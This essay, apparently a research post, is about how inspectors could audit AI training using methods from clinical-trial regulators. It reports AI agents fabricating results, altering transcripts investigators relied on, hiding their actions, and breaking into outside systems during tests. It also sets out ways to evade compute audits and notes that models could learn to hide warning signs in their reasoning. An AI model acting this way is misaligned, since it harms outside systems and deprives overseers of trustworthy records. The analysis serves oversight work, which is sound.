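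Sampling by GPU-hour is also harder to game. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) discusses developers who split or modify their workloads to avoid regulation. If a rule covers only large jobs, a company could divide one run into 1,000 small ones. The pieces would use as many GPU-hours in total as the original, so the inspector's chance of sampling some part of the run would not change. The inspector would still have to recognise that the pieces belong together, which the chain of checkpoints should show.

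Dean and Larsen propose this kind of sampling for audits of computing power. A company would sort its logged workloads into categories, such as serving customers and research to make models more capable, and publish the total for each, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as research without significant effects on capabilities. The sample would be random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. An outside auditor would verify the whole disclosure.

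The published descriptions would let outsiders judge whether the company was using its categories honestly. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the computing power in that category, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If they used 1%, the chance would be only 26%. Thirty draws is therefore a reasonable number for detecting large-scale mislabelling, the kind that would matter for slowing AI development.

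Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. Two of the attacks that worry them most are using computing power outside the company and disguising capabilities research as other work. Their estimate of a 6% error assumes additional measures against cheating. Nobody has tested this figure on a real company, and Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

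The proposed log would hold no transcripts for customers whose agreements say the company keeps none of their text. If the auditor drew one of these workloads, they would see the account, the model and the number of tokens, but not what the model wrote. A company could disguise the production of synthetic training data as this kind of customer traffic. The log would record whether each workload feeds into training, but the auditor would have to verify that entry some other way.

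Even if the 6% figure is right, that error is much too large for checking how a company trained a model. It would be 2.6 million of the 44 million GPU-hours. A fine-tuning job might take 440 GPU-hours, so 6,000 such jobs could fit within the error.

### Looking for something rare

Suppose one of those 440-hour jobs fine-tuned the model on a harmful dataset. The job used 0.001% of the computing power, so an inspector who checked 30 random GPU-hours would have a 0.03% chance of picking one from that job. Checking 30 of the 10,000 jobs at random would raise the chance to only 0.3%. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to check about 300,000 random GPU-hours or 9,500 jobs.

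A job that uses little computing power would hardly matter for slowing AI development, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, treat such activities as negligible when they classify a company's work. An inspector of training cannot ignore small jobs, because a small dataset late in training can change how a model behaves. Westover and Sheffield also prefer to classify harmless work as capabilities research than to let real capabilities research through, and an inspector could sensibly err in the same direction when deciding what to check.

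A targeted search suits rare problems much better. The inspector can trace the released model's chain of checkpoints, which might leave 60 jobs out of 10,000, few enough to check individually. The inspector can then list every dataset those jobs loaded, look for any that nobody had reviewed, and search all the datasets for the virology papers. The inspector may never see the harmful job if it is outside that chain. Such a job could still have affected the released model indirectly, by training another model that wrote synthetic data for it, so the inspector should trace the checkpoints of those models too.

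The FDA's risk factors also translate well enough to help an inspector decide where to look first.

| What draws attention to a trial site | What could draw attention in training |
|---|---|
| It enrolled many patients | The job used a lot of computing power, or the model read the dataset many times |
| It strongly affects the main result | The model's safety scores rose sharply after this job |
| Its data are outliers | A filter removed almost nothing, or rewards in one environment suddenly jumped |
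| Someone complained | An engineer raised a concern about a grader |
| It reported serious side effects | The model misbehaved in this environment |
| It often departed from the protocol | Staff ran jobs with a required check turned off |
| Nobody has inspected it recently | Nobody has reviewed the grader since its code changed |

Some of these signs can mislead. A trial site that reports many side effects may just be honest, and an environment with many recorded problems may be the one staff watch most closely. A developer that knows which factors inspectors use can also keep questionable work small and quiet, as a trial site could. A targeted search finds only the kinds of problem the inspector thought to look for.

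An inspector would probably want to combine these methods. With time to examine 150 of 10,000 jobs, they could take the 50 largest, draw 59 at random from the rest, and use the remaining 41 places for jobs flagged by a search, an outlier or a complaint. They could use the random jobs to check whether poor records were common, and the flagged jobs to follow up suspicions. Like the FDA, they should expect to check more jobs when they find a problem. If they found that one grader was given the model's reasoning, for example, they would want to check every other grader by the same team.

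### Fixing the list before the draw

The developer has to finalize the complete list of records, and give the inspector a hash (a digital fingerprint) covering the list and the contents of each record, before anyone knows which records the inspector will draw. Otherwise, if the inspector drew a job that ran with a misconfigured filter, staff could claim the entry was a duplicate and remove it, or correct the manifest before handing it over. The hash would let the inspector detect either change.

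The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer exports the list from the cluster's scheduling system, calculates a hash of every record on it, and combines these into one top hash.
2. The inspector receives the top hash and the number of records, and writes down the time.
3. The inspector draws random numbers and tells the developer which records they correspond to.
4. The developer hands over those records within an agreed time, and the inspector checks each against the top hash.

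Hashing the training data would take little computation. At four bytes a token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes. A single processor core that hashes a gigabyte a second would finish in about 17 hours, and a developer could use many cores.

Neither side should control the random numbers. A developer that could predict them would know which records to clean up, and an inspector who chose them privately might be accused of redrawing until something bad came up. The two sides could agree in advance to use a public source, such as the next day's lottery numbers, as the starting point for a program that generates the sample, so that anyone could repeat the draw.

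Two proposals for verifying international agreements on AI are designed on the assumption that the company may be lying, so it must commit to its evidence before it learns what the verifier will check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network devices that capture evidence of what ran on the hardware. The verifier first receives signed hashes of this evidence and then demands a random part of the original. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a device that records fingerprints of all the encrypted traffic passing through it. The verifier would then pick outputs at random, and the company would have to show that permitted computations on the recorded inputs predict those outputs well.

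If the developer cannot produce a record, the inspector should count it as a failure and not draw another in its place. A sample in which missing records have been replaced, like the one the publishers say OpenAI gave them, covers only the records the developer could produce. If 6 of 59 records are missing, that may be the inspector's most important finding.

### What a list leaves out

A fixed list can still be incomplete. Even a perfect sample of 44 million logged GPU-hours gives the inspector no information about another 6 million that nobody logged. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore gives the auditor two tasks, to check that the computing power they can see was used as the company claims and that the company is using no other computing power.

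For the second task, the inspector can sample from the hardware instead of the log. They would pick one chip and one hour at random from a list of the company's chips and their hours, and ask which job was running. If 6 million of 50 million GPU-hours were missing from the log, 24 draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing hour. METR's completeness check at OpenAI worked similarly, but sampled messages instead of chips. Unlike comparing the totals, sampling from the hardware also shows the inspector where and when the missing work took place.

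The company could answer that the chip was idle. Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure puts idle computing power at 7%, including spare machines, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use. That figure is plausible, but a company could hide a job by reporting the chips running it as idle, since an idle chip has no manifest for the inspector to check. The inspector needs a measurement independent of the company's records, such as the electricity the chip used. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a check of this kind, which compares the current flowing into a GPU with a reference recording. A corrupt reference can make the check fail without any warning, so the inspector would have to control how the recording was made.

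Another way is to have a device build the list, so that nobody at the company can leave things out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a computing cluster. An auditor could later demand any item and check it against its hash. This is meant to show that no undeclared workloads ran, and others would have to judge whether the declared ones were acceptable. The method works only if the device covers every connection, so somebody would have to inspect the cables.

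The list of chips can be incomplete too. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than hunting for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to include small sites as well. For a company under domestic inspection, the list is probably more likely to omit rented computing power, which the cloud provider's bills would help inspectors find.

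After inspectors count the chips and check the declared work, Scher and Thiergart would have the data centre show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This works well for the violation they had in mind, a large forbidden training run. If inspectors could explain all but 1% of 50 million GPU-hours, the remaining 500,000 would be too few for a second pretraining run of 22 million, but enough for more than 1,100 fine-tuning jobs of 440 hours each.

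A realistic count of chips won't rule out a job that small, so the inspector has to rely on other traces, such as an unexplained checkpoint in the released model's history. Staff may also know about the job, since someone at the company had to start it or instruct the agent that did. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. An inspector could privately ask the staff who work with the released model whether they know of any training that is missing from the list.

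## What would inspectors probably find wrong?

Inspectors of clinical trials seldom prove that anyone invented data. They far more often find departures from the protocol, missing or contradictory records, or a company's failure to supervise the people working for it. AI developers have already admitted similar errors, so clinical findings are a reasonable guide to what a first inspection of AI training would find.

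### What drug regulators find

The FDA classified 609 inspections of investigators in fiscal year 2024 and found nothing objectionable in 484 of them, according to its *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*. It reportedly carried out 692 that year, and the classified total is probably lower because the FDA counts inspections by classification date.

The European Medicines Agency's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2025) covers 67 inspections and reports an average of five critical or major findings per inspection. The newest figures from the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), are in its *GCP Inspections Metrics Report* (2023) and cover the year to March 2020.

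| Regulator and period | Inspections | Serious findings | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, fiscal year 2024 | 609 of investigators | "Official action indicated" after 15 (2.5%), "voluntary action indicated" after 110 (18%) | Protocol not followed, inadequate patient records |
| European Medicines Agency, 2024 | 67 | 11 critical and 324 major findings | Essential documents (41 findings), source records (38), monitoring of trial sites (35) |
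| MHRA, April 2019 to March 2020 | 36, with results for 31 | A critical finding in 8 (26%), a major or critical one in at least 27 (87%) | Safety reporting (5 of 13 critical findings), data integrity (3) |

The share of inspections with serious findings ranges from 2.5% to 87%, largely because the FDA classifies each inspection as a whole, while the MHRA grades each departure separately. An AI company could quote whichever kind of figure made it look better, so whoever sets up inspections of training should decide how findings will be graded before the first visit.

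The problems are similar on both sides of the Atlantic. *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites*, by Weinman, Peloquin and DeLalio, reviews 42 warning letters that the FDA sent after inspections of research between 2019 and 2024. In 25, the agency cited a failure to follow the protocol. Some doctors had enrolled ineligible patients to help them get the drug. In 13, the agency cited someone for running a trial without first filing the required application. Several of these people argued that the rules did not apply to them because they were practising ordinary medicine or testing a food supplement. AI researchers could easily make a similar argument about side experiments they do not log.

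Regulators differ in whom they hold responsible. All 10 warning letters the FDA sent in 2025 went to investigators, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*. European inspectors attributed 177 of their 335 findings to sponsors and only 71 to investigators. Visits to sponsors produced an average of 8.4 critical or major findings, compared with 3.9 for visits to trial sites. Inspectors faulted sponsors for late or missing monitoring visits and for never auditing their contractors. Some sponsors had not audited any of their own processes either.

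An AI developer combines the roles of sponsor and investigator. Its closest clinical equivalent is the sponsor-investigator, a doctor who both starts a trial and runs it. Between 2020 and 2024 the FDA called for official action after 12 of the 52 sponsor-investigator inspections it classified (23%), compared with 43 of 2,775 (1.5%) for ordinary investigators. Combining the roles may not be what causes the difference, because many sponsor-investigators are doctors who don't know the rules, and the FDA may visit some of them because it already suspects a problem. But a sponsor-investigator often lacks the people an ordinary investigator's sponsor sends to check the files.

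### Carelessness and fabrication

Careless staff leave gaps and contradictions in the file that an inspector can see. In drug trials, the European Medicines Agency lists late data entry, forms that disagree with the patient's file, missing training records, and sensitive data kept in Excel. Errors like these should favour the drug about as often as they count against it, and somebody can usually explain them.

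Carelessness can still make a record useless. In one trial the MHRA inspected, the protocol adjusted each patient's dose for weight, but inspectors could not establish what dose anyone had received because the labels, ordering system emails, shipping records and batch certificates all omitted it. A run manifest that names a dataset but omits its version would have the same fault.

Fabrication tends to look tidier, so the evidence usually turns up in records the forger did not control or in the numbers themselves. RAPS describes a letter in which the FDA said that a laboratory appeared to have reused skin from one donor and recorded the results as if they came from other donors in a separate study. Nearly identical results from different studies exposed the apparent reuse. Weinman and colleagues mention that a US court sent a study coordinator to prison for 40 months and a research assistant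 for 24 for falsifying data to make it look as though people were taking part in trials when they were not.

Some records are consistent with either explanation. At a contractor that runs trials for sponsors, the MHRA found that staff had locked a trial's database several times, including three times after the release of data showing who had received which treatment. After the sponsor had seen the results, staff went back to trial sites with questions about the main outcome, and one site replaced a missing value with a number. Staff had also repeated the main analysis several times, and nobody could tell the inspectors why. The p-value, the statistic that usually decides whether a trial has succeeded, kept changing. The audit trail had not accurately recorded the changes, and another system's audit trail was unavailable because its outside supplier had shut the system down.

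The inspectors graded the problem critical without having to decide whether anyone had cheated, because unreliable data are enough under the definitions in MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines*. Inspectors of AI training should adopt the same rule. If a developer ran a safety test eight times, got eight different scores and cannot explain why it published the fifth, the published score is unreliable whatever the motive.

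### What inspections miss

Fraud can survive years of routine inspections. Cetero Research ran a laboratory in Houston that tested samples from trial participants for drug companies. Patrick Stone, an FDA inspector, had visited it many times over a decade, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. In June 2009 a whistleblower prompted the company to alert the FDA, ProPublica reports. When Stone and two colleagues arrived the following May, the laboratory's president said "You got us," as Stone recalled, and handed over eight carts of files.

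The FDA's (2010) first finding against Cetero was that staff had falsified source records of how they extracted participants' samples in numerous studies. The falsification came to light only because a former employee reported it.

Inspectors do sometimes catch fraud of this kind. In autumn 2015 they visited Semler Research in Bangalore, which tested whether generic drugs behave in the body like the originals. They found that someone had substituted and manipulated participants' samples, and the FDA told drug companies they would have to repeat the studies Semler had done for them. A whistleblower exposed Cetero, an inspection exposed Semler, and a comparison of results exposed the skin laboratory. AI companies need all three checks, and only the comparison can run without people.

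Even when inspectors find something serious, the public may not hear about it. Charles Seife, a journalist, examined 78 journal articles from 57 clinical trials in which the FDA had found significant problems at a site. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), he reported that only 3 of the articles mentioned the problems and that no corrections or retractions followed. According to Science-Based Medicine, inspectors had found false information in 22 of these trials, poor records in 35 and departures from the protocol in 42. Seife selected trials with bad inspections, so these figures do not show how common fraud is in trials generally.

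Seife probably saw only part of the problem, because the FDA blacks out names in the documents it releases. He wrote in Slate (2015) that he and his students examined documents on about 600 trials in which a researcher had failed an inspection, and could identify the drug and the company in only about 100. In 2011 the FDA announced that years of Cetero's studies were potentially worthless, but it neither withdrew nor named the drugs involved.

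A finding about AI training would be of little use to the public unless it named the model and the claim it affects. An inspector could publish "the developer's statement that graders never saw this model's reasoning is false" without revealing anything about the training recipe. Model releases should also include the finding for as long as the model is on sale, because developers, like drug companies, have little reason to repeat bad news in their own publications.

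### Errors that AI developers have admitted

Most public evidence about errors in AI training comes from the companies themselves, especially Anthropic. One error there let graders read models' private reasoning and affected at least five models, and misconfigured data filters went unnoticed for several generations of models. Anthropic also found a bug that had trained a model on examples of misbehaviour, but caught it early enough to restart training from before the mistake. OpenAI found the same kind of grading error in its own training only by scanning the records of past runs.

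Errors also occur in testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal anything.

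An inspector could detect this fault without understanding the models. The description of the test, like a protocol, specifies an isolated environment, so any connection to an outside address in the network traffic log contradicts it. A developer could also have a program inside each environment try to reach an outside server before the test starts, and save the result. An inspector who found 400 environments but only 310 saved results would know to check the 90 without one.

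Nobody at OpenAI realised for at least a week that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face was able to reconstruct much of the attack from its own records, and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

All these errors look more like carelessness than fabrication. But AI agents also create records, and some agents have been dishonest. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results, and others tried to hide what they had done. At OpenAI, agents altered parts of some of the transcripts that investigators later relied on.

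This matters for training because agents increasingly start jobs and write code there. A nurse who invented a patient would need help from other departments, but an agent with broad permissions could change the results, manifest and log by itself in a few minutes. An inspector should ask which logs the agents could write to, and check the agents' work against at least one log they could not write to.

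Anthropic's prominence in this evidence probably reflects its willingness to disclose more than its standards. A developer that has never reported a training error may never have searched for one. An inspector could check by asking for evidence of a search. A company that has scanned its graders' inputs, for example, can produce the program it used, the date of the scan and the number of attempts covered.

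### A graded list of likely findings

Inspectors of AI training could adapt the grades that the MHRA uses for clinical trials. The MHRA grades a finding as critical if a serious departure from the law endangered participants or made the data unreliable. It also does so when several major findings together show a systematic failure, when an organisation has not fixed a major problem that inspectors already reported, or when the trial documents are too incomplete to inspect. A finding is major if it could become critical unless the organisation deals with it, or if it consists of several departures in one area. The MHRA calls everything else "other", which in practice means minor.

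When the table applies the grades to AI, "participants" means people the model could harm, and "data" means the developer's claims about how it trained and tested the model. "Documented" means a developer has admitted the problem or outsiders have recorded it. "Inferred" means clinical inspectors find an equivalent problem and nothing about AI companies suggests they would avoid it.

| Grade | Likely finding | Basis |
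|---|---|---|
| Critical | Graders received reasoning that the developer had said they would not see | Documented at Anthropic, with a similar problem at OpenAI |
| Critical | A fault continued after the developer believed it had fixed it | Documented at Anthropic |
| Critical | A test environment meant to be isolated was connected to the internet | Documented at Anthropic |
| Critical | The developer cannot list every job and dataset behind a released model | Inferred from the UK rule on incomplete trial documents |
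| Critical | A person or an AI agent invented or altered training records | Inferred, though agents have fabricated results and altered transcripts in other work |
| Major | A filter left in data that it was supposed to remove | Documented at Anthropic |
| Major | A job's settings taught the model the wrong part of each example | Documented at Anthropic |
| Major | Staff repeated a safety test without recording why, or kept only some of the scores | Inferred from the trial whose p-value kept changing |
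| Major | People could edit the logs of their own work | Inferred from unreliable audit trails in trials |
| Major | A supplier of training data or tests cannot produce its records | Inferred from suppliers that shut down systems or deleted trial data |
| Minor | A published score belongs to a slightly different checkpoint | Documented by the K2 Team, which disclosed it |
| Minor | Nobody has written down what some of the fields in a log mean | Documented at OpenAI |
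| Minor | Staff completed manifests late or left out times | Inferred for late entries; the K2 Team documents a missing time |

The grade would depend on what the developer had claimed. A filter that leaves a few research transcripts in the training data is a major problem. If it had left in the virology papers that a company publicly promised to exclude, the finding would be critical, because the company would have broken its promise and the model might help someone make a pathogen. Exposing fewer than one attempt in 10,000 to a grader probably changes a model very little, but it would still make a developer's claim that it never did so false. Inspectors could grade the false claim and the effect on the model separately, so that readers don't confuse them.

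Minor findings would probably be the most common. *MHRA's GCP Inspection Metrics* reports totals of 13 critical, 79 major and 193 other, less serious findings. If an AI company received a report with 20 findings, 13 of them might concern missing times and unlabelled files. A long list of minor findings could distract readers from the most serious one.

Departures from protocol, the most common finding in clinical trial inspections, would be rarer in AI inspections, at least at first. Most training runs have no protocol, so inspectors would instead find decisions that nobody had written down. A low number of departures would then be a bad sign. The number would probably rise as developers began to write down their promises in detail, and a newspaper might mistakenly report this as a decline in standards.

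### Repairing what inspectors find

In the UK, an organisation must respond to an inspection with a corrective and preventive action plan that explains how it will fix each fault and stop it from happening again. The MHRA may also require an impact assessment to determine what else the fault affected. A separate group at the agency reviews every critical finding and can call for an early second inspection, suspend the trial's authorisation or pursue a prosecution.

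The FDA expects much the same from a site that receives a Form 483. Weinman and colleagues advise sites to say how they will check that a repair worked. The agency has rejected replies that promised staff training without explaining how it would prevent a repeat, blamed a contractor, or said only that the doctor had stopped doing research. An AI developer that answered a finding by saying it had retired the model would be making the same kind of excuse as the doctor who had stopped doing research.

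Blaming a contractor would not work well either. In the trial with the deleted outcome data, a contractor had deleted the data without the drug company's approval. The company described the steps it had taken, but the FDA found the reply too vague about how it would prevent similar violations, and the problems delayed any approval of the drug.

Repairs often fail. All four critical findings at the drug companies in the MHRA's figures involved safety-reporting problems that the companies had not properly fixed after an earlier inspection. Inspectors required a university trials unit to do an impact assessment to look for serious side effects that staff should have reported. The unit found none, but the MHRA found three at the next inspection. Similarly, Anthropic believed it had removed almost all the sources of exposed reasoning, then discovered more. In each case, the organisation that made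 the mistake also checked the repair.

For graders that had seen a model's reasoning, a good plan might look like this:

1. The developer stops the affected jobs and corrects the code that passed the reasoning on.
2. It searches the grader inputs of every earlier job, including those for models already on sale, and reports the number of exposed attempts for each model.
3. It has a single shared program prepare the input for every grader and remove the reasoning, so that separate teams no longer write their own versions.
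4. It inserts a random phrase into the reasoning of a few attempts in every environment, and someone outside the team that made the repair searches the graders' inputs for that phrase each week.

The fourth step would catch a new environment that bypasses the shared program if the environment saves its graders' inputs. The plan should also set a deadline for an inspector to repeat the search.

Correcting the model itself is harder. A clinical trial sponsor can remove a bad site's patients from its dataset and rerun the statistics in an afternoon, but a developer cannot remove one training environment's influence from a finished model. The developer can return to a checkpoint from before the fault, but then loses all later training. If the fault is discovered after release, the developer could instead retrain without the affected data and see whether the model behaves differently. METR recommends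 such tests for investigating serious incidents, according to The Decoder. They resemble the sensitivity analysis that the FDA requests for doubtful trial data, but cost far more. For many faults, the practical remedy will be to tell users what happened and train the next model properly.

Another difficulty is the delay between finding a problem and fixing it. In March 2024 the MHRA inspected Nottingham University Hospitals, which had not had such an inspection for ten years, and made two critical findings, one of them about oversight of the trials that the hospitals sponsored. Nearly two years later, Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *MHRA Regulatory Inspection* (2026) was still listing the actions taken. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that a frontier developer releases a major model roughly every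 110 days, which would be about six models over the same period.

Internal audit could shorten the delay. Gomez and colleagues describe a team that checks a company's controls and reports directly to the board, so that the managers it audits cannot easily overrule it. Listed companies, banks and public bodies routinely have such teams. In frontier AI, outside checks mostly concern particular capabilities and safeguards, and Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that anyone checks whether a company as a whole follows its own safety framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers that sign it a reason to set up internal audit, because they must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks and report the results to the board.

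Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three levels. Audits of a model test its behaviour and dangerous capabilities. They need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of systems check things such as access controls, logging and monitoring, which change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills needed. Audits of governance examine who makes decisions and who can stop a release, and they are the cheapest. Checking training records would mostly be a systems audit, so it should be affordable, although an auditor would need a specialist's help to judge whether a grader's code was sound.

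They see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company and specialists from outside. An entirely internal team keeps secrets better than an outside firm but may be less independent. They also recommend auditing different things at different intervals. An annual audit of training records would come after about three major releases, so an auditor might check the count from every data filter monthly and review the rules for approving a release yearly.

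An internal auditor could plausibly have caught several of the errors that Anthropic admitted. Monthly reviews of filter counts would have revealed a filter that removed nothing, and testing each environment's connections would have revealed the ones that reached the internet. These checks are dull and researchers have little reason to do them, which is a good argument for paying other people to do them.

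Internal audit would be much weaker against deliberate fraud by senior staff. Cetero's president admitted to the FDA that much of the laboratory's work was fraudulent, and a board that relied on its managers' records would have had little chance of discovering it. The MHRA accepts tips from whistleblowers and, in rare cases, inspects with little or no notice. AI inspectors would need to be able to do both.

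Inspectors could also use internal audits to decide how much checking to do themselves. If the company's auditor found 2 incomplete manifests in a sample of 60, and an inspector found 9 in another 60 from the same list, the inspector should doubt the rest of the auditor's work and widen the search. Companies may write less candid audit reports if they expect an inspector to read them, so the inspector could ask only for the list of audits, the samples drawn and the number of faults in each.

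## Does being inspectable limit how a developer can build models?

Answering an inspector's findings takes engineers' time, but developers worry more that a duty to be inspectable might rule out some ways of building models. Most of what inspectors need would put little burden on developers, while a few requirements would affect how they design models or do research.

| Weight | Requirement | What an inspector could not establish without it | What the developer would have to change |
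|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Store data and checkpoints | Whether the recorded steps lead to the released model | Stop deleting old datasets and checkpoints |
| Light | Log jobs and graders' inputs | What each grader saw | Run every job through a system that logs it |
| Medium | Keep failed experiments | How many versions the developer tried before the one it reported | Stop treating small experiments as scratch work |
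| Medium | Write a plan before a large run | Whether the developer chose its tests after seeing the results | Decide on exclusions and release tests before starting |
| Medium | Record changes during a run | Who changed course, and why | Write down the reason at the time |
| Heavy | Freeze versions of a model that keeps learning | Which version testers examined, and what it has learned since | Update the model in batches, using only data it may keep |
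| Heavy | Keep reasoning readable | Why the model acted as it did | Avoid designs in which models reason without words |
| Heaviest | Trace the work of AI agents | Whose decision a change was, and whether anyone understood it | Limit what agents can change without a person's approval |

### What storage and logging cost

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, saves 1,000 checkpoints, and keeps the transcripts of its models' work. A realistic number of transcripts is about 481 million, which is how many Anthropic searched to identify four tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The costs below assume that storing a terabyte costs $20 a month if staff can read the data immediately, and $1 a month in an archive where data takes hours to retrieve.

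| Record | Assumptions | Size | Immediate access, per year | Archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 4 bytes per token | 80 terabytes | $19,000 | $1,000 |
| Checkpoints | 12 bytes per parameter, including the training state | 12 petabytes | $2.9 million | $144,000 |
| Transcripts | 50,000 tokens each, 4 bytes per token | 96 terabytes | $23,000 | $1,200 |

A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, which here comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. On GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that would take about 83 million GPU-hours, or $167 million at $2 an hour. Keeping every checkpoint in immediately accessible storage for a year would add 1.7% to that cost, and archiving them would add less than 0.1%.

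Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth of them, the run would cost about $17 million, and keeping its checkpoints immediately accessible for a year would add 17% to that. The developer would then have good reason to archive most of them. Either way, storage is a tiny part of a leading company's spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

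Saving checkpoints also takes time. At 100 gigabytes a second, writing a 12-terabyte checkpoint takes two minutes, so saving 1,000 of them would take 33 hours if training stopped for each one. Software can do most of the writing while training continues.

The more serious problem with a large archive is security. The last few hundred checkpoints of a run are nearly as valuable to a thief as the released model, and a company that used to delete them would have to guard them for years. It could encrypt the archive and require two people to open it.

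### Failed experiments, plans and changes

A developer could keep a manifest and the final scores for every experiment, and checkpoints only for runs above a certain size. The manifest and scores might take up 100 kilobytes per experiment, so records of a million experiments would fit in 100 gigabytes. Keeping every file from every failed experiment would be expensive and is unnecessary. Researchers would have to change their habits, because they could no longer try something on a few GPUs and delete all trace of it.

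The cluster's scheduling system should write these records automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any other month since counting began in January 2025, and people working at that pace will forget to write things down. Drug trials, where an unreported trial is the equivalent of a deleted experiment, show the risk of relying on people to keep records. A US law of 2007 strengthened the duty to register trials and report their results, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (2019) cites an early estimate that, of the trials covered by the law and registered between 2008 and 2012, only 13.4% reported results on time and 38.3% reported them at all. A later evaluation found that 64.5% of industry-sponsored trials had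 reported some results.

A trial protocol fixes nearly everything in advance, but a training plan that did so would be out of date within days. An inspector would need only a two-page plan listing the data the developer promises to leave out, what graders may see, and the safety tests the model must pass before release, with the pass marks. The developer could still change the data mixture, the settings and the number of phases. Marin's team, for example, could still have added a training phase because it was short of time. The developer would lose only the freedom to see the scores before choosing which test counts.

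The developer has to write the plan before the run starts. According to *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024), a study of drug industry productivity, sponsors register a large proportion of trials after the start date. A plan registered late is weak evidence of the original intent. An AI developer could avoid this problem by having its scheduling system block any large job until an outside auditor has received the hash of the plan.

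Requiring advance approval for changes, as trials do, would restrict developers much more than requiring a record of them. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 GPUs cost $480,000 a day, whether or not they are working. If a run needed 40 returns to earlier checkpoints, as the K2 Team's did, and each waited a day for approval, the developer would lose 40 days and about $19 million. Writing down the reason for each return might take ten minutes, or less than seven hours in total. An inspector needs to see the dated reason but does not need to agree with it. A second person's approval makes sense for the few changes that affect a promise the developer has made, such as turning off the filter for virology papers.

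### Models that keep learning

A developer could keep adjusting a model's parameters as people use it, so that it learns from their corrections. If the parameters changed every few minutes, the model in use on Tuesday would differ from the one that was safety-tested on Monday. An inspector looking into a harmful answer could not tell which version gave it.

The developer could solve part of this by updating the model in daily batches. Each day it would train the model on the new examples, run a fixed set of tests, save a checkpoint and record its hash. Daily checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model would take up about 4.4 petabytes a year, which the developer could easily afford. But users would wait up to a day for the model to learn from a correction.

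The data are harder to deal with than the checkpoints, because they come from customers' conversations and many customers want the developer to keep nothing. This creates commercial pressure to keep less. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun a public test of a service that detects misuse without keeping any of a business customer's data. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026.

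A developer that trains on a conversation and then deletes it cannot later show what the model learned from. It could keep a hash of each conversation, which would let a customer who still has a copy prove that it was in the training data, but an inspector could not read conversations for which no copy exists. The safest rule would be to train only on conversations the developer has permission to keep, but that would exclude some of the most useful data, including the work of businesses that pay for the strictest privacy terms.

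### Reasoning that people can read

Inspectors can read a model's reasoning only because the model writes it in words. A developer might get better or cheaper results from a model that passes long lists of numbers, instead of text, from one step of its reasoning to the next. The developer might also reward short reasoning until the text became a shorthand that only the model could interpret.

An inspector could still establish which data such a model was trained on, what each grader received and what scores the grader gave, but not whether the model had recognised a test or why it had taken a particular action. METR's investigators could not have used a log of actions alone to work out how OpenAI's agents reasoned.

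The easiest way to comply with a rule requiring readable reasoning would be to reward reasoning that looks clear, which could teach the model to hide warning signs. The rule should therefore restrict the developer's choice of methods. The developer would agree not to adopt designs in which reasoning bypasses text, and not to grade the text for clarity. Even then, the written reasoning might not accurately reflect what determined the model's behaviour.

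The burden of this rule depends on how much better models turn out to be when they reason without words. If the advantage is small, developers lose little and keep a useful tool for finding their own mistakes. If it is large, a company that followed the rule would lose customers to one that did not, and it would probably abandon the rule unless its competitors had to follow it too.

### When AI agents do the research

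AI agents now do much of the work that inspectors would want to trace. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Its engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as they had in 2024. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

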